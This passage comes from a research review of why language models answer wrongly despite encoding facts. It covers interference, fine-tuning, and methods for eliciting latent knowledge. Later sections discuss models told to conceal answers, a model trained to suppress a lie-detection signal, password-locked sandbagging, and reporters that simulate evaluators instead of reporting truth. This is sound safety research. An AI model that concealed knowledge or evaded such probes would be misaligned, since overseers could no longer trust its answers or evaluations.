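This nearly meets the definition of interference. The model knew the facts but gave the rival answer, and it answered correctly more often when the researchers weakened the cue for the rival. The control phrase made no difference, so the improvement did not come from shortening the question.

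A score of 52.4% is close to chance for a choice between two names, so the model may only have lost its preference for the rival. However, correct answers fell to 25.9% when the other phrase was also missing, which suggests the model was using that phrase to find the right answer. The phrase may also contain the fact that decides the question, in which case removing it should cause more errors whether or not anything competes with it.

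The competition was also fairly close, since the model already gave the right answer in 38% of samples. The researchers had chosen the phrases because removing them changed the relative probabilities of the two names, so the direction of the result was expected. The test shows that removing the rival's phrase also changed the sampled answers, but it raised the share of right answers by only 14.5 percentage points, even in cases chosen for strong competition.

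### Strong associations in correct answers

Strong associations were just as common when the model was right as when it was wrong. Removing a phrase about a scientist's career changed the preference between the two names by an average of 0.50 for correct answers and 0.45 for errors, on the same log-probability scale. When Llama described the scientist whose profile contained the phrase, it used the phrase about 40% of the time for both correct answers and errors, compared with 7% or 8% for the other scientist.

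Errors contained somewhat more competition than correct answers. In the average error, 19.3% of phrase pairs pushed strongly in opposite directions, compared with 13.7% in the average correct answer (95% interval for the difference, 2.3 to 8.7 percentage points). The difference is probably real, but too small for competing phrases alone to separate most errors from correct answers.

Tong and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect errors from how the model responds when phrases are removed from the question. It reached an AUROC of 0.910 on the questions whose facts Llama knew. Using hidden states from the unaltered question gave 0.894, so removing phrases added little in Llama. It helped more in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.853.

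ScientistQA also differs from plain recall questions, such as who wrote a book, where the model has to produce the name itself. Its questions name both candidates, so the rival is already in the prompt, and they usually require the model to apply a negative condition, such as "did not formulate special relativity", which it can overlook.

### Four types of error

Tong and colleagues used their formula to divide errors into four types. They assigned each of Llama's errors to a type by testing whether the model knew the relevant facts and by repeating the question. Their version of TriviaQA gave Llama two answers to choose from.

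| Type | What goes wrong | ScientistQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model has no clear answer even with the right association active | 43% | 37% |
| Wrong knowledge | The right association leads to a false answer | 5% | 48% |
| Context distraction | The model knows the answer, but the question activates a rival association more strongly | 35% | 11% |
| Unstable inference | The associations are about equally strong, so small changes decide the answer | 15% | 2% |

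Context distraction is the closest of these to interference. It accounts for about a third of errors on ScientistQA, which the researchers designed to provoke it, but only 11% of errors on the more ordinary TriviaQA questions. Tong and colleagues warn that the figures are not strictly comparable, because the rules for assigning errors differed between tests. The labels are also imprecise. On ScientistQA questions whose facts the model supposedly knew, 15% of errors were still labeled knowledge deficits.

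### New facts that disturb old ones

A competing association can also form after a model has learned a fact. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the training included only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

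Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The model may have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. It may learn to answer even when it doesn't know, because every training example rewards an answer. Or the new facts may interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

Researchers taught a language model which countries a large number of invented places were in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena". Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points after training on city-like names, but by no more than 4 after training on codes.

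Limited capacity and a habit of answering should have done similar damage in both cases, because both used the same number of facts and the same form of training. The researchers also made names that were partly city-like and partly code. They measured how closely the model's hidden states for the new names resembled those for real cities, then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

| New names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Drop in accuracy on real places |
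|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage grew with the similarity, as expected in a linear associative memory when a new key overlaps with an old one. The damage was also greater for facts that the model had known less reliably. Accuracy on them fell from about 64% to 43% in the experiment with 16,000 facts.

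The difference between names and codes has another possible explanation. The researchers assigned countries at random, so "Bergadena" might be in Greece or Japan. Thousands of such names, unlike codes, could teach the model that the sound of a place name is no guide to its country. If the model had relied partly on such clues for real cities, as BERT did with surnames, its accuracy would fall even if it still knew where each city was.

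Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of this loss with self-distillation, which trains the model on the new facts while keeping its output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. In the first experiment, this reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. In the test with 10,000 city-like names, matching the earlier copy's probabilities for its 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough, but matching them for 76 random tokens did not help. This suggests that the damage involves changes in the probabilities of plausible answers, which would include a competing answer.

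The experiments do not show whether the old facts survived training. Kaplan and colleagues call the process interference, but if training erased the facts, it is overwriting under the earlier definition. They accept that some of the errors may come from impaired recall. Giving the fine-tuned model the original passages, as WikiProfile does, would help show how many of the facts it now gets wrong are still encoded.

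## Recovering the answer and eliciting latent knowledge

The earlier experiments showed that a model can know a fact and still answer wrongly, but the researchers almost always knew the right answer beforehand. It is harder to get a fact out of a model when nobody can check the answer, and AI safety researchers treat this as a separate problem.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose forecasts look good. But a thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would look the same as if the diamond were safe.

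The predictor's internal states must reflect the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the false picture. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is what a model represents about the world, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. Christiano and colleagues consider extracting this knowledge by training a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

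People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers match when people judge correctly. Once the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the data better.

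Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put this into mathematical form. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y$ really equals $y$. It is honest if the model considers no other value more probable:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \geq \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every value } \hat{y}$$

Here $\Pr_A$ is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world, and $o$ is what it observes.

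One paper proves that if the feedback contains mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. A model may also learn to simulate the evaluator when the feedback is perfect. Suppose a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of them correct. The questions "Is this code correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" then have the same answer throughout training. Their answers differ only when code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers only training that doesn't favour some models over others that perform equally well, so it doesn't rule out methods that use internal states or favour honest models in some other way.

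### Why recall failure is a different problem

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may also have knowledge that it doesn't report, but it isn't necessarily withholding anything. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, whether its answer is honest depends on what counts as its beliefs. Model A in the first section gave Sydney a probability of 61% and Canberra 31%. If those probabilities are its beliefs, "Sydney" is an honest mistake, but if its beliefs are whatever it can supply when completing an encyclopedia passage, the same answer is dishonest. The proofs avoid this ambiguity by assuming that every model uses its picture of the world as well as possible. A model that stores a fact but cannot retrieve it violates that assumption.

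A stronger incentive to be honest therefore may not help, since the model may already be giving the answer it assigns the highest probability. The two reporters don't conflict here either, because people can look up Australia's capital, and a model that told them what they believe would also say Canberra.

The two cases may also differ in whether the model is using the information. The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the video, so the tampering affects its computation on that input. A fact stored in a language model may play no part in the computation if the question doesn't lead the model to retrieve it. In many of the errors that Jiang and colleagues traced through Llama 2, the correct answer was not prominent even at the best layer, so a reporter may sometimes have had no correct answer to translate.

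The two problems can occur together. A model might fail to recall something that no person knows, and then neither human feedback nor a reference book would expose the error.

### From an encoded fact to a recovered answer

It is tempting to conclude that if a model encodes a fact, some method can elicit it. The argument has four steps:

1. The model encodes the fact, so it gives the right answer under at least one favourable test.
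2. Someone who does not know the answer can set up such a test.
3. The answer comes from the model and not from the test.
4. If different tests produce different answers, there is a way to tell which one is the stored fact.

Step 1 is true by definition, but it guarantees only that one suitable input exists.

Step 2 fails for methods that need the answer in advance. A researcher who corrects an error about the 1900 Olympics by supplying "P" must already know that the answer is Paris. Sok and colleagues avoided this by trying every letter and digit, but that left 36 answers to choose from, and choosing the most probable one barely raised accuracy. WikiProfile's encoding test has the same limitation, because its designers had to know the answer to cut each passage just before it.

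Step 3 fails when the method supplies the knowledge itself. In an extreme case, a program could detect the word "Australia" in a model's hidden states, look up the capital in an encyclopedia, and "recover" Canberra from a model that had never learned it. A probe trained on enough labelled examples can do this to a lesser degree. Christiano and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internal states, because the reporter can then supply the structure that people hope to find in the model.

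Even if a method adds nothing, step 4 may fail. For the Volvo B58, the output probabilities favoured BMW and the probe favoured "Volvo Buses". The researchers knew which was right, but someone who didn't would have had two conflicting signals. For the diamond, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and rejecting an action if any of them reports tampering. That makes sense where a false alarm does little harm, but it doesn't help to choose among a dozen possible bus makers.

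### Thinking before answering

Thinking recovered many encoded facts on WikiProfile, and it works without knowing the right answer or having access to the model's internal states. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Thinking to Recall* why thinking helps with questions that involve no real reasoning. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B) and 2,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

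The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Thinking raised it for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gap remained at 100 samples, so thinking brought out some answers that the models almost never gave directly.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. A model that gives the right year 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing it at least once in 100 samples, the same chance as a model that picks at random from 50 candidate years. Accuracy on a single answer is harder to raise by guessing. The table shows this accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

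| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated to the length of the usual thinking | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The repeated phrase contains no information about the question, yet it produced more than three-quarters of the gain. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to extra computation, since each additional token gives the network more steps before it answers. They also tried using the phrase only once, to check whether the model just works better in thinking mode. This did worse than repeating the phrase, which shows that length matters, although the mode may account for part of the gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

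For example, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it wrote nothing useful before answering. It also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but not with the single phrase.

The content of the thinking also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. Even with thinking off, the model did better with this list than with meaningless text of similar length. They call this effect factual priming and conclude that it accounts for most of the benefit of thinking, but they based this conclusion on pass@k. On single answers, filler alone came close to the full effect.

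It is also unclear how the facts affect the answer. The filter removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list, and the remaining facts can narrow the choice. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla, but it correctly named Birendra after seeing a list of the first nine kings. The list may have helped the model recall Birendra, or it may have ruled out nine candidates and made the sequence easy to continue.

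Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked the extracted facts with a web search. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were right when all the facts were correct, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which would explain some of the gap, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This relies on the web search, so some of the knowledge comes from outside the model.

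Extra computation and related facts could help by weakening a rival answer, but they could equally help by strengthening a correct answer that had no serious competitor. So none of this shows that a rival had kept the model from answering correctly.

Training can improve this kind of thinking. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four reasoning models did not reason as well as they could on recall questions by default. Telling the models to think step by step helped, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also improved recall. So an incentive can help with recall failure if it teaches a model to search its memory better, but trainers can only reward correct answers to questions whose answers they already have.

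### Looking for truth without labels

If labelled answers let a probe learn from its trainers, one remedy is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed an influential method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". After an adjustment that removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" endings, a probe assigns the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises this quantity:

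$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The training never uses the right answers.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this loss cannot single out truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the first term is $(h - h)^2 = 0$, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that detects city names therefore achieves the minimum loss.

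The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training would find them. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search often learned to tell the two words apart, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50%. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a random opinion attributed to someone called Alice. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

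The method appears to find whatever is most prominent in the hidden states. Alice's opinion resembles the output of a human simulator because both are clear, consistent signals about what somebody believes. The same weakness could matter for interference, where the strength of an association might be more prominent than the truth, but these experiments did not test that.

The method still needs some labelled answers to establish which end of the probe's scale means "true", because its loss is symmetric between truth and falsehood.

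A more recent method compares the options within a question. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, subtracted the average hidden state of a question's options from each option's hidden state and took the main direction in which they still differed. On a broad multiple-choice test, this direction identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.812, compared with 0.825 for a direction fitted with labels and 0.25 for chance. Dingeto still used labels to choose which direction to keep.

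Dingeto argues that comparing options within a question answers the objection about prominent features. This comparison removes features that all the options share, such as the question's topic. But a sentence that gave Alice's choice would still set one option apart from the others, and a rival answer's fame might too.

### Recognising the answer among candidates

The main part of Dingeto's study adapts a police technique, in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and look for a stronger reaction to it. The method takes questions that a model can answer, and averages the difference between the hidden state at the correct option, $x_{\text{right}}$, and the mean hidden state at the wrong ones, $\bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}$:

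$$w = \text{average of } \left(x_{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

For a new question, it selects the option whose hidden state lies furthest in the direction $w$.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to hide what they knew. The method still identified the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions whose answers the models did not know, balanced accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, close to chance. A direction found from ten known questions worked nearly as well as one found from 160.

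The models also seem to use this information to some extent. When Dingeto added the direction to the hidden states at a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is better causal evidence than most probing studies provide, although the intervention failed far more often than it worked.

The results concern concealment rather than recall failure. Dingeto counted a question as known if a model answered it correctly when it had no reason to hide anything. Questions that a model honestly got wrong therefore fell into the unknown group, where the method found little. The questions were multiple choice, so a fact that a model could pick from a list but never produce unaided would have counted as known. The study did not include cases where a model tries to recall a name, fails, and gives a competing one instead.

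A smaller experiment by Dingeto came closer. Dingeto had a model answer TriviaQA questions freely and kept those where its samples included both a right and a wrong answer. The method chose a right answer 71% of the time, compared with 56% for choosing the most common sample. As with the probe that picked "Blaenavon" over "Caerleon", the right answer already had to be among the samples.

The method can also miss knowledge that a model has. Dingeto trained a model to suppress the signal, and on questions the model could still answer, the signal fell to the level seen on questions it didn't know. A low reading is therefore ambiguous, especially if the developers might have trained the model to pass such a test.

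### Repair after fine-tuning

Some apparent recall failures need a different remedy because the model has the answer but expresses it badly. *Knowing but Not Saying* examines 300 TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly before further training on medical multiple-choice questions but incorrectly afterward.

In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the reply. The medical training had taught the model to give an option and then explain it, but the test accepted only an exact match to a short answer. In one type of error, the model began correctly and then continued into an explanation. Grading by meaning would accept many such replies.

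Showing the model four worked examples before the question recovered the answer in 270 of the 300 cases (90%). Only 232 of the 300 were format errors, so the examples must also have corrected at least 38 of the other 68. Some of those 68 were acceptable answers that the exact-match test had rejected, but others named the wrong person or thing, so some real errors were probably recall failures that an ordinary prompt could reverse.

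The researchers also tried to prevent the damage by keeping the model's next-token probabilities on 10,000 Wikipedia passages close to those of the original model while training it on medicine. The table shows the share of TriviaQA answers that matched exactly.

| Model | Before medical training | After ordinary training | After training with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 44.0% | 51.6% |
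| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0% | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30.6% | 1.0% | 9.0% |

The correction recovered about a third of the loss in Llama and almost none in the larger Qwen model. Training Llama on the same passages as ordinary text lowered its score to 32.9%, so the benefit came from preserving the original probabilities. But most of the loss was due to format, so much of the gain may be a return to short answers. The self-distillation used by Kaplan and colleagues works similarly, and it is equally unclear how much of its benefit comes from better recall.

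### What each method requires

The table compares these methods with four from earlier sections. "Very low rank" means the model would almost never produce the right answer by itself.

| Method | Needs the right answer? | Needs internal states? | Works at very low rank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | No | No | Sometimes |
| Unsupervised truth direction | Only as a candidate, plus a few labels | Yes | Not tested |
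| Recognition among candidates | As a candidate | Yes | Not tested on recall failures |
| Repair after fine-tuning | No | Needs access to the weights | Not tested |
| Supplied first token | Yes, its first token | No | Yes, for about 30% of errors below rank 1,000 |
| Reranking by a probe | As a candidate | Yes | Only if someone adds the answer |
| Contrastive decoding | No | Needs output probabilities | No, it ignores very unlikely tokens |
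| Keyword removal | Yes, to choose the phrase | Yes, at the input | Not tested |

Most methods that can reach a very unlikely answer require someone to supply all or part of it. Researchers can use them to show that a model holds a fact, but not to learn something new from the model. Letting the model think is the main exception, but it doesn't show which recovered answers are correct.

A list of all plausible candidates would avoid the problem for some questions. There are fewer than 200 countries, so a probe could score all of them for a question about which country a city is in. No such list exists for a question about the author of an obscure book, and a longer list gives more wrong names a chance to score highest.

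Among these methods, keyword removal acts directly on a competing association, and contrastive decoding acts on it indirectly by favouring answers that depend on a neglected word. The other methods could work just as well if the right answer were weak and no other answer competed with it, so their success does not show that interference caused the original error.

### What a wrong answer or a successful probe shows

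A wrong answer is weak evidence that a strong model lacks a fact. The profiles that Calderon and colleagues report imply that GPT-5 had encoded roughly seven in eight of the facts it failed on when answering without thinking, compared with about one in seven for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Even if the encoding test somewhat overcounts encoded facts, a wrong answer therefore suggests a recall failure in GPT-5 and a lack of knowledge in the smallest Gemma 3 model.

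Eliciting latent knowledge matters most in tests of dangerous knowledge, where developers may want to show that a model doesn't have it. Asking each question once, without letting the model think first, would not be enough. Testers can also vary the wording, let the model think and give it a few worked examples, all with little effort and without knowing the answer. A model that still fails might reveal the fact under some other prompt but is unlikely to give it to an ordinary user.

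Finding the right answer with a probe is weak evidence that a model is hiding it. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to questions with four options. It is concealing the answer to 2 of them, knows but failed to retrieve the answer to 20, and does not know the other 78. Suppose also that a probe finds the right option for 80% of the questions whose answers the model knows and 30% of the rest, rates close to those Dingeto measured. The probe will then succeed on about 41 questions, and the model is concealing the answer to fewer than 2 of those.

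Dingeto also built a detector that flags an answer when it differs from the option the model seems to recognise. The tests compared answers the model concealed with answers it did not know. The detector could not tell a lie from an honest recall failure, because both would produce the same mismatch.

Changing the model's reasons to answer well would give better evidence of concealment. A model that has learned to hide an answer unless it sees a password gives the right answer once the password appears, whereas a recall failure should not depend on a password. But Simhi and colleagues found that small changes of setting can also cause ordinary errors, so a changed answer is not enough to show concealment. To distinguish concealment from ordinary error, evaluators would have to compare many questions in settings that are alike in wording and difficulty and differ only in whether a right answer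 has consequences for the model.
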